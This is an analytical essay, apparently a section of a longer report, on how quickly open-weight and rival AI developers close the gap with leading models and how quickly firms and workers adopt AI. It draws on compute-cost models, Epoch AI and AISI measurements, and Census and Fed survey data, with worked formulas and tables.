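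Computing power was the main obstacle to catching up with GPT-3. Cottier estimated that OpenAI's final training run cost $12 million and Meta's $1.7 million, or $49 million and $6 million including failed attempts and preliminary experiments. Much of the saving came from newer chips. In a typical project, salaries cost about a sixteenth as much as computing, and the raw text for GPT-3 cost less than $1 million to collect.

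The next obstacle was a shortage of skilled staff, which more money could partly offset. With $2 million for computing, only the best three to seven laboratories could have reproduced GPT-3, because no others could train such a large model with so little waste. With $10 million, a team of about four people with two years' relevant experience between them could have done it, because the budget left room for mistakes.

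Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but they had not realised how useful it would be or how predictably models improve with size. They learned both from OpenAI's publications. Cottier estimated that without those publications, another developer would have needed about six more months to make either discovery, with a range of one to 18 months.

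Published details also helped poorer developers more than richer ones. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, saved about a month by copying many of GPT-3's training settings. It lost about two months because nobody had published suitable training code, whereas Meta, with more staff, lost about two weeks.

Cottier warned that many of his estimates could be wrong by a large factor and that all his cases came from one narrow field. He also did most of the research before ChatGPT showed how much money a language model could earn. After that, rivals no longer had to learn from a research paper that such models were worth building.

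### Why capabilities spread while the leader stays ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of catching up. A developer spends i dollars on training compute. Hardware prices determine how many operations b this buys, and algorithms determine what performance p those operations achieve:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

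Both functions rise over time, as they do in Cotra's forecast, and this has two effects. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance each year, which helps the richest developers too.

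Cottier's figures show a fall from $12 million to $1.7 million in two years, which means that training became about 2.7 times as efficient each year. Suppose that this rate continues, that a new capability costs $100 million to train today, and that three developers always spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million respectively on their largest runs.

| Years from now | Cost of the capability | Developers who can afford it | What $100 million buys, at today's prices |
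|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | the richest | $100 million of training |
| 2.3 | $10 million | the two richest | $1 billion of training |
| 4.6 | $1 million | all three | $10 billion of training |

By the time the second developer has the capability, the richest can train a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start. If R is the ratio of two developers' budgets and g is the factor by which training becomes more efficient each year, then

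catch-up lag = ln R / ln g.

With R = 10 and g = 2.7, the lag is 2.3 years, and it stays the same for every later capability if R and g don't change. The model therefore gives Takahashi's constant rate under those two fairly strict conditions.

Neither condition has held. The cost of the largest training runs has recently grown about 2.4-fold a year. If the leader raises its spending at that rate and a rival doesn't, the lag grows by almost 11 months every year. If both raise their spending at that rate, the rival keeps a budget one-tenth the size of the leader's. The lag still falls to about 15 months, because the rival's growing budget brings it to the leader's old level sooner.

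The model also assumes that everyone gets better methods at the same time. Pilz and colleagues point out that this is increasingly untrue. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If rivals get every new algorithm a year late, the lag grows by up to a year.

A ceiling on performance helps other developers catch up with a richer one. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, which leaves the richer developer little room to do better. But a tiny advantage can still be worth a lot where one side wins only if another loses, as in high-speed trading.

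Finally, developers in the model can use only the AI systems they train themselves. But when a company publishes a system's parameters, people who could not have paid to train it get its capability all at once. Running a system is far cheaper than training it. Cottier estimated that one copy of BLOOM could write 150 million words in a day for $240 of computing.

### What the measurements found

Cottier later led a study of open models at Epoch AI. In November 2024 he told TIME that the best open models matched closed ones after about a year. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released that July, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out.

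Epoch AI has since measured the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it put the average lag since January 2023 at three months, or 7 points on the index. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI repeated the analysis in May 2026 and found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, since January. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

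That seems inconsistent with a lag of four months because of how Edwards and Emberson measured the lag. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model then available, found the latest date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better, and counted the days since that date.

To decide which differences were significant, they repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated every model's score. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This rule is generous, because a model can pass it while probably being worse. When they required a higher estimated score instead, the average lag rose to six months. A rough check based on the rate of progress gives a similar figure. Epoch AI found that the leading score had risen by 14 points a year since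 September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes about seven months.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured models' hacking ability with 70 short tasks of its own, ranging from problems for beginners to problems for experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a closed model five months older than itself.

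AISI also let the models attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far, on average, as a closed model released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was released seven months before it and was not a leading model at hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. Overall, it estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

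Later figures are at the upper end of the range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page listing its work on the subject, gives a lag of six to seven months on hacking in October 2026. It gives about seven months on a test, published in September, of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| What was compared | Period or date of the open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and the first downloadable equals | May–July 2022 | 23–26 |
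| GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 |
| Many benchmarks, generous rule | January 2023 – October 2025 | 3 |
| Hacking tests, AISI | January–September 2025 | 6–10 |
| Many benchmarks, generous rule | January–May 2026 | 4 |
| Many benchmarks, strict rule | January–May 2026 | 6 |
| Hacking tests, AISI | April–June 2026 | 4–7 |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 |
| Hacking tests, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 |

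### When to start the clock

The table lists 16 months for one model in 2024 but an average of three months for a period that includes 2024. Part of the difference comes from the generous rule, and part comes from the date from which the months are counted.

Suppose a closed model leads from January until a better one replaces it in June, and an open-weight model matches the January model in September. AISI counts from release to release, which gives a lag of eight months. Epoch AI's index method counts from June, when the January model was surpassed, which gives three. A model that leads for a long time, as GPT-4 did in 2023, therefore adds many months to AISI's measure but none to Epoch AI's.

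The release-to-release lag measures how long a company had a capability to itself, while Epoch AI's measure shows how out of date the best open-weight model is today.

The measured lag also depends on which days are counted. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, uses an index from the firm Artificial Analysis and measures the lag only when a new open-weight model beats all earlier open-weight models. The lag is shortest on those days, then grows by a day every day until the next such model appears. Epoch AI's daily average includes the days in between.

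Developers of closed models catch up with one another much faster. In the data behind the May 2026 estimate, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all released models in the nine weeks from early February to early April that score between 155 and 158. The uncertainty in each score is larger than the differences between them. The best open-weight model at the end of that period scored about 150. A lag of four to seven months is therefore much too long an estimate of how far ahead of every rival a company can expect to stay.

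### Is the lag constant?

The lag on open-weight models was far shorter in 2026 than in 2022 by any measure, so a 2022 forecast that assumed a constant two-year lag would have been badly wrong. The figures have been steadier since 2025, but they still vary by about a factor of two, and whether the lag is growing or shrinking depends on the source. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, while AISI's range fell. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for its V4-Pro in 2026.

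Average lags also hide sudden changes. In January 2025, a month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI describes it as a rival to OpenAI's o1, which had appeared as a preview four months earlier. Models of this kind were new, and OpenAI had not had time to scale them up very far, so a small developer could reach o1's level cheaply. The lag may shrink whenever the leaders adopt a new approach and grow again as they spend more on it.

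Better algorithms alone do not explain how quickly open-weight models have caught up. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Moonshot used about an eleventh as much training compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year and everyone has the same ones, an eleventh of the compute should mean a lag of

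ln 11 / ln 3 ≈ 2.2 years.

Moonshot may have had better methods than OpenAI, or the index may flatter its model. It may also have learned from its rivals' models.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can shorten the lag a good deal, because the follower can imitate good answers without discovering how to produce them. But distillation requires access to the stronger model, so it can start only after a release, and the leader can make it harder by closing suspicious accounts or hiding the model's reasoning.

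Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3, set a record among open-weight models in hacking tests by AISI and its American counterpart, but The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Its headline gives distillation as a possible reason. This could be because closed models refuse many hacking requests from the public, leaving few good answers to imitate. Outsiders can't check this without knowing what data Moonshot used.

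### Fewer chips for rivals

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, where most of the leading open-weight models now come from. In terms of the model by Pilz and colleagues, such controls raise a rival's cost of computing. If training becomes four times as efficient each year, roughly the recent rate for algorithms and hardware together, doubling a rival's costs adds

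ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5 years

to the lag, and a tenfold increase adds about 20 months.

The measured lags have not increased by that much since 2022. That doesn't prove the controls failed, because the lag might have fallen further without them, and Chinese companies could still use chips they had bought earlier or versions made to comply with the rules. The effect of the controls is also hard to separate from the effect of having less money. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. Start-ups of that size would have had fewer chips than Anthropic even without the controls.

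Comparing models' test scores doesn't show all the effects of a chip shortage. If two developers have equally good models, but one has enough chips to run a million copies and the other only ten thousand, the first has more power.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

All of these lags start when outsiders can test the leader's model, but the leader has it earlier. Edwards and Emberson note that closed developers do not always release their best models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. This makes their estimate too low. The rival may hold its model back for a while too, so

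lag between laboratories = lag between releases + leader's delay − rival's delay.

If an open-weight model is released four months after the closed model it matches, the true lag between their developers may be longer. It is six months if the leader held its finished model for three months before release and the rival held its own for one. Since a leader's advantage can grow exponentially with the lag, the extra two months could matter more than they seem.

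Correcting for publication delays can lengthen or shorten the estimated lag, as with GPT-3 and Gopher. DeepMind published Gopher 19 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published four months earlier than it did, which would make the lag 23 months. But DeepMind had produced Gopher a year before publishing it, so the real lag was about 11 months. An observer who relied on publication dates would have overestimated OpenAI's lead by about eight months.

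Open-weight developers usually have less reason to delay a release, since publishing quickly gains them attention. Estimates of their lag therefore probably need a larger correction for the leader's delay than for their own. When a company never releases a model, as with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, the statistics don't include rivals' lag behind it. Rivals also can't distil a model they can't access, so withholding it may lengthen the lag as well as hide it.

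### Matching a score and matching a capability

Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on similar questions. Edwards and Emberson report evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, and suggest this kind of training as a plausible reason. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, likewise presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals do. It adds that the Chinese models are still strong, though very far behind on a few unusual tests.

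Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of test matters. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks in the results Moonshot published for the model, which it announced in July 2026. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Those results alone suggested that the lag was close to zero, but government testers found the wide gap in hacking skills soon afterwards.

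Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old models on AISI's short tasks but fell further behind on long attacks, where a model has to plan and recover from mistakes over many steps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A lag measured on short tests probably underestimates the lag on work that takes hours or days.

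Many uses require only a certain level of skill, and a model that is six months behind may already have it despite its lower score. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Firefox's developers had published these fixes but not yet sent them to users.

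## Use of AI by firms and workers: does adoption run at a constant rate?

Open-weight developers now match leading models within months, but few Americans use their models. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6 per cent of consumers who used AI used open-source models. Forecasting the first machine's economic effects therefore requires estimating how quickly users adopt the technology as well as how quickly rival developers match it. Economists usually estimate the rate of adoption by fitting a logistic curve, in which r sets the steepness and K the ceiling.

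### Hybrid corn and other precedents

The economist Zvi Griliches, in *Hybrid Corn* (1957), studied how American farmers took up hybrid seed, which gave bigger harvests than ordinary seed but had to be bought again every year. He fitted a logistic curve to the share of each state's corn acreage that farmers planted with hybrids. The curves fitted well, but r was about 1.0 a year in Iowa and only about 0.5 in Alabama. On a logistic curve,

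years from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling = ln 81 / r ≈ 4.4 / r,

so the change took a little over four years in Iowa and almost nine in Alabama.

Griliches attributed most of the difference to profit. Farmers switched faster where hybrids added more to the harvest and where the average farm grew more corn. Alabama's farmers also started about a decade after Iowa's because they had to wait for suitable seed. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region and began with the most profitable markets.

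Takahashi's assumption of a constant rate therefore held fairly well within a state but not between states. A forecaster who applied Iowa's r to Alabama would have expected Alabama to change twice as fast as it did.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used a much larger sample in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), estimating when 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, reached each of 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was about four years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. These lags measure only how long a technology took to arrive in a country, so we can infer little from them about how many people there use it. The sample also consists of technologies that eventually spread widely, so it is a poor guide to how often a new one will.

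### The cost of a wrong ceiling

A forecaster can estimate the growth rate r well and still be badly wrong about the ceiling K. Modis's ceiling of 72 per cent for internet use was about 20 points too low for the United States, an error of nearly 70 million people in a country of about 340 million.

An error in the assumed ceiling on adoption is hard to detect from early data. Suppose that 5 per cent of people use a product in one year and 20 per cent use it five years later. Logistic curves with ceilings of 72 and 92 per cent can both pass through those two points.

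| Year | Share if K = 72% | Share if K = 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 48% | 53% |
| 15 | 66% | 80% |
| 30 | 72% | 92% |

After ten years the forecasts differ by only five points, which a survey could easily miss. After 15 years they differ by 14.

Griliches also had trouble predicting the ceiling on adoption. He put it at around 80 per cent for some southern states, but Robert Dixon returned to the data in 1980 and found that farmers had gone well past that. A ceiling can rise when the product improves or gets cheaper, and smartphones probably raised the ceiling for the internet in this way.

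Fitting a single adoption curve is especially hard for AI because the word covers a series of products. Fisher and Severini describe Kurzweil's view that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, while its successors start new, steeper curves. If he is right, chatbot use could level off just as firms begin to use AI agents. A statistician who asked only about "AI" would then see one curve with a ceiling that keeps moving.

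### What the Census figures imply

The longest official series comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent said they had used it to produce goods or services, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI and Employment* (2026). By late 2025 the share was about 10 per cent. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions" instead. On this broader question the share was 18 per cent, and it rose to 22 per cent by the end of July 2026, according to Tu-Uyen Tran of the Minneapolis Fed in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

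Two points are enough to work out r for a given ceiling. If the share rises from s₁ to s₂ in t years,

r = [ln(s₂/(K − s₂)) − ln(s₁/(K − s₁))] / t.

With K = 100 per cent, the narrow question gives

r = [ln(10/90) − ln(3.7/96.3)] / 2.2 = (−2.197 + 3.259) / 2.2 ≈ 0.48

and the broad question, over eight months, gives

r = [ln(22/78) − ln(18/82)] / 0.667 = (−1.266 + 1.516) / 0.667 ≈ 0.38.

Both rates are lower than the rate for hybrid corn in Alabama. At 0.38 a year, adoption by firms would take almost 12 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent.

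Whether adoption has slowed depends on the ceiling. The last column shows the curve for the broad question extended to July 2030.

| Ceiling K | r, narrow question | r, broad question | Share of firms in July 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.48 | 0.38 | 56% |
| 80% | 0.49 | 0.40 | 52% |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 43% |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.91 | 30% |

If adoption has a ceiling of 100 per cent, the rate seems to fall. With a ceiling of 50 per cent it hardly changes, and with 30 per cent it rises by more than half. Nobody knows the right ceiling. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that the most common reason firms gave for not planning to use AI was that it didn't apply to their operations. If those firms are right, a low ceiling is plausible, but a better product could change their minds.

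Rounding also makes r uncertain. If the published figures rise from 18 to 22 per cent, the unrounded rise could be as small as 18.5 to 21.5 per cent or as large as 17.5 to 22.5 per cent. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, r could then lie between 0.28 and 0.47, before allowing for sampling error. The broad question has not run for long enough to show whether the rate has changed.

### An uneven climb

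The narrow question was asked for longer, and by that measure adoption did not grow at a constant rate. BNN Bloomberg's *AI use by U.S. businesses small but growing rapidly* reports that 5.4 per cent of businesses used AI in February 2024. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the share grew by 68 per cent, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 5.7 to 9.6 per cent. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, these figures give the following rates.

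| Period | Share of firms | r |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 – February 2024 | 3.7% to 5.4% | 0.95 |
| February – September 2024 | 5.4% to 5.7% | 0.1 |
| September 2024 – September 2025 | 5.7% to 9.6% | 0.56 |

Small changes in the survey can change these rates a lot, especially over a few months. Still, extending the trend from the first five months would have given a forecast of about 20 per cent of firms using AI by September 2025, more than twice the actual share.

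Growth also looked insecure at the end of 2025. Mint reported an estimate that the share weighted by employment had recently fallen by a percentage point to 11 per cent, with a sharp fall at the largest businesses. However, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use grew between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones.

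Firms' own plans have predicted their use of AI with mixed accuracy. In early 2024 their answers implied that 6.6 per cent would be using AI by that autumn, but the actual share was about one percentage point lower. Two years later they expected 22 per cent to be using it within six months, and the share roughly reached that level. In July 2026 they expected a rise of three percentage points in six months, which would mean an r of about 0.33.

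A national rate can also fall without any firm becoming slower to adopt. Suppose a fifth of firms are in digital industries, where 30 per cent use AI and r is 0.6. The rest are in other industries, where 5 per cent use it and r is 0.2. Nationally, 10 per cent of firms use AI now, 28 per cent will in five years and 42 per cent in ten. The r calculated from these national figures is 0.25 for the first five years and 0.13 for the next five. It falls, although r is constant within each group, because few digital firms are left to adopt AI after the first five years.

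The real differences between industries are about as large as in this example. In May 2026, 40 per cent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 14 per cent in retail. Garcia Luna puts the share below 10 per cent in construction, transport, agriculture, and hotels and restaurants.

### Why the two questions cannot be joined

A consultancy that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no to the Census Bureau in October 2025 and yes in December, without changing how it used AI. Joining the two series would count such firms as new adopters. The combined series would rise from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to 22 per cent in July 2026, giving an r of about 0.69, well above the rate on either question.

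Multiplying the old figures by a constant doesn't make them comparable with the new ones. Allen found that the change of wording raised reported use by 47 per cent in professional services and by 159 per cent in manufacturing. Manufacturers seem to use AI much more in their offices than on their production lines. The right multiplier therefore depends on the mix of industries, and it probably also changed over time, because chatbots made office uses easier. To link the series properly, the bureau would have had to ask both questions for a while.

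### How 18 per cent and 78 per cent can both be right

Other surveys from about the same time give much higher figures.

| What the researchers counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI, Census Bureau | November 2025 – January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 – January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs, Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | 41% |
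| Employees who use AI at work, Gallup | February 2026 | 50% |
| Labour force at firms that use AI, Atlanta Fed | November 2025 | 78% |

Most of the gap comes from what researchers count. Suppose an economy has nine firms with five employees each and one firm with 455. Only the large firm uses AI, and 150 of its employees use it. Then 10 per cent of firms use AI, 91 per cent of workers are at a firm that uses it, and 30 per cent of workers use it themselves.

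Real firms are nearly as lopsided. John Haltiwanger, an economist who worked on the Census study, explains in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that 90 per cent of American firms have fewer than 20 employees and together employ about a fifth of workers. When he and his colleagues adjusted their data to resemble the executive surveys' mix of firm sizes and industries, they got adoption rates of 50 to 70 per cent. This is good evidence that the Census and executive surveys describe the same economy.

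Weighting the Census figures by employment closes only part of the gap, raising them to 32 per cent against the Atlanta Fed's 78. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report using AI, and that firms answering the Census Bureau may leave out minor uses. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues report that only about 10 per cent of the businesses they approached responded. If firms that use AI are more or less willing than others to respond, even a sample of 117,000 will be biased.

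The change over time matters more to a forecaster than the level, and the surveys differ on both. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33 per cent in August 2024 to 45 per cent in May 2026 (St. Louis Fed, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026). With a ceiling of 100 per cent, r is 0.29. Gallup's share rose from 21 per cent in mid-2023 to 50 per cent in February 2026 (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026), which gives an r of 0.50 with the same ceiling.

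Some results don't fit a logistic curve, which never falls. Mint cites work by Jon Hartley of Stanford and colleagues, who found that the share of Americans using generative AI at work dropped from 46 per cent in June 2025 to 37 per cent in September. Others show much faster growth. Human Progress' *Regional businesses are adopting AI without widespread layoffs* quotes regional surveys in which the share of service firms using AI rose from 40 per cent to more than 60 per cent in a year, which implies a rate r of at least 0.8.

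### Any use and intensive use

All these figures count someone who asked a chatbot one question last week the same as someone who works with it all day. In the November 2025 wave of the Real-Time Population Survey, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35 per cent had used it in the past week and 12 per cent had used it every day that week. Gallup found 13 per cent using AI daily in February 2026.

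The share of people who use AI can be much higher than the share of working hours in which they use it. In a hypothetical office of 100 people, 13 use AI for an hour every working day, 37 use it for an hour a week and the rest never use it. Half the office has adopted AI, but people use it in only 102 of the 4,000 hours they work each week, or less than 3 per cent.

Executives don't seem to be much heavier users. In a survey of about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69 per cent used some form of AI, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). The executives who responded used it for an average of about 1.5 hours a week, and 28 per cent never used it.

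The St. Louis Fed's researchers found that in more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3 per cent of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them. Firms show a similar pattern. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of firms with AI use it in only one to three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Tran reports that about half of AI-using firms did not appear to use it for any of the tasks the Census Bureau listed.

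In November 2026, economists told Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, that use of AI was "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). The St. Louis Fed had already used almost the same words, as had *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed American executives. The agreement is impressive because it covers both workers and managers, though the economists may have drawn on these same surveys.

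Intensive use may grow at a different rate from any use, and the evidence on its growth is thin. Mint reports that the share of working-age adults using generative AI every day at work rose only from 12.1 to 12.6 per cent between August 2024 and August 2025. Allen's figures, from the same survey but for workers, imply a rise from 9 to 12 per cent between November 2024 and November 2025. The choice of starting month seems to determine whether daily use appears flat or appears to grow by a third a year.

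Some evidence suggests that use will deepen. Researchers at the St. Louis Fed found that people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, even compared with others who did similar work. They may have learned by using it, although enthusiasts may simply have started earlier.

Countries may also differ more in how intensively they use AI than in when they first get it. In a later study of many technologies, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrived, but falling further behind in how intensively people used it.

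### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, separate the invention of new AI methods, the development of applications that use them, and the adoption of those applications. Each stage has its own speed limits. A laboratory may produce a better model every few months, while a hospital needs years to change how its staff work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

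They give three main reasons why adoption is the slow part:

1. Safety. Where mistakes are costly, people have to test a system thoroughly before relying on it. Hospitals that didn't had reason to regret it. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms.
2. Organisation. Firms gain most from a general technology after they rearrange their work around it. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines before electric motors paid off.
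3. Regulation. Fields such as medicine and aviation already have strict rules, and new systems have to satisfy them.

They also anticipated the distinction between using AI at all and using it intensively. They pointed out that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Later evidence mostly supports them on adoption. Medical secretaries do a lot of paperwork, and a common measure of what AI can do predicts that 61 per cent of them would use it. The St. Louis Fed found that only 17 per cent do, and suggests that privacy rules and the consequences of errors may explain such gaps. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers are among the exceptions. Half of them use AI, about twice the predicted share, which suggests that people adopt it quickly when they can decide how to do their work.

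The cost of reorganising also helps explain why large firms are ahead. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) distinguishes the fixed cost of fitting AI into a firm's systems from the cost of running it. Suppose the fixed cost is $200,000 and AI then saves $1,000 per employee each year, after running costs. A firm with 1,000 employees recovers the fixed cost in about ten weeks, while a firm with ten employees needs 20 years. Griliches found much the same with corn, where bigger plantings made learning about a new seed more worthwhile. If software makers reduce the fixed cost, r could rise sharply among small firms, which are most of the firms in the Census figures.

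Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has so far added little to aggregate productivity, and that the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. They still expect large and lasting effects because AI is spreading widely, leading to related inventions and still improving. Soto and colleagues add that productivity gains from such technologies have historically come years after the investment. The lack of a visible gain in 2026 is therefore consistent with both a slow transformation and a faster one.

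### Laboratories that adopt their own AI

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker when applied to AI research. A laboratory can use its own model on the day training ends. Its staff already know how the model works and can often check its output by running the code it writes, and no regulator has to approve its use. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, capabilities could advance quickly while most firms still use chatbots for tasks such as writing advertisements. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes a leading company that automates its research well before the rest of the economy catches up.

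The companies' own figures suggest that adoption inside laboratories has been very fast. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, the Reuters figures imply an r of at least 7 a year, more than 14 times the rate for American firms on either Census question. They also measure a share of work, which is much closer to intensive use.

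OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities.

Anthropic and OpenAI both report on themselves and gain from looking advanced. Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of the work Claude led, and people supervised that work. OpenAI chose its own definition of an intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

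A high share of the code also doesn't translate directly into faster research. Suppose that researchers spend 40 per cent of their time writing code and AI lets them do it five times as fast. The other 60 per cent takes as long as before, so

overall speed = 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/5) ≈ 1.5 times.

Even if writing code took no time, research would be only about 1.7 times as fast. METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved nearly twice as fast with the help of AI is better evidence, because it concerns results. It suggests AI is already helping with more than writing code, at least at Anthropic.

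Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a laboratory can't learn everything from its own work. A model that is excellent at programming may still need experience in hospitals or courts before it is reliable there, and it can gain that experience only as fast as those institutions allow. Laboratories also depend on ordinary adopters for money, because training runs cost more each year and investors expect customers to pay for them eventually. If firms go on using AI for only an hour or two a week, developers may not earn enough to buy the chips that their automated researchers need.
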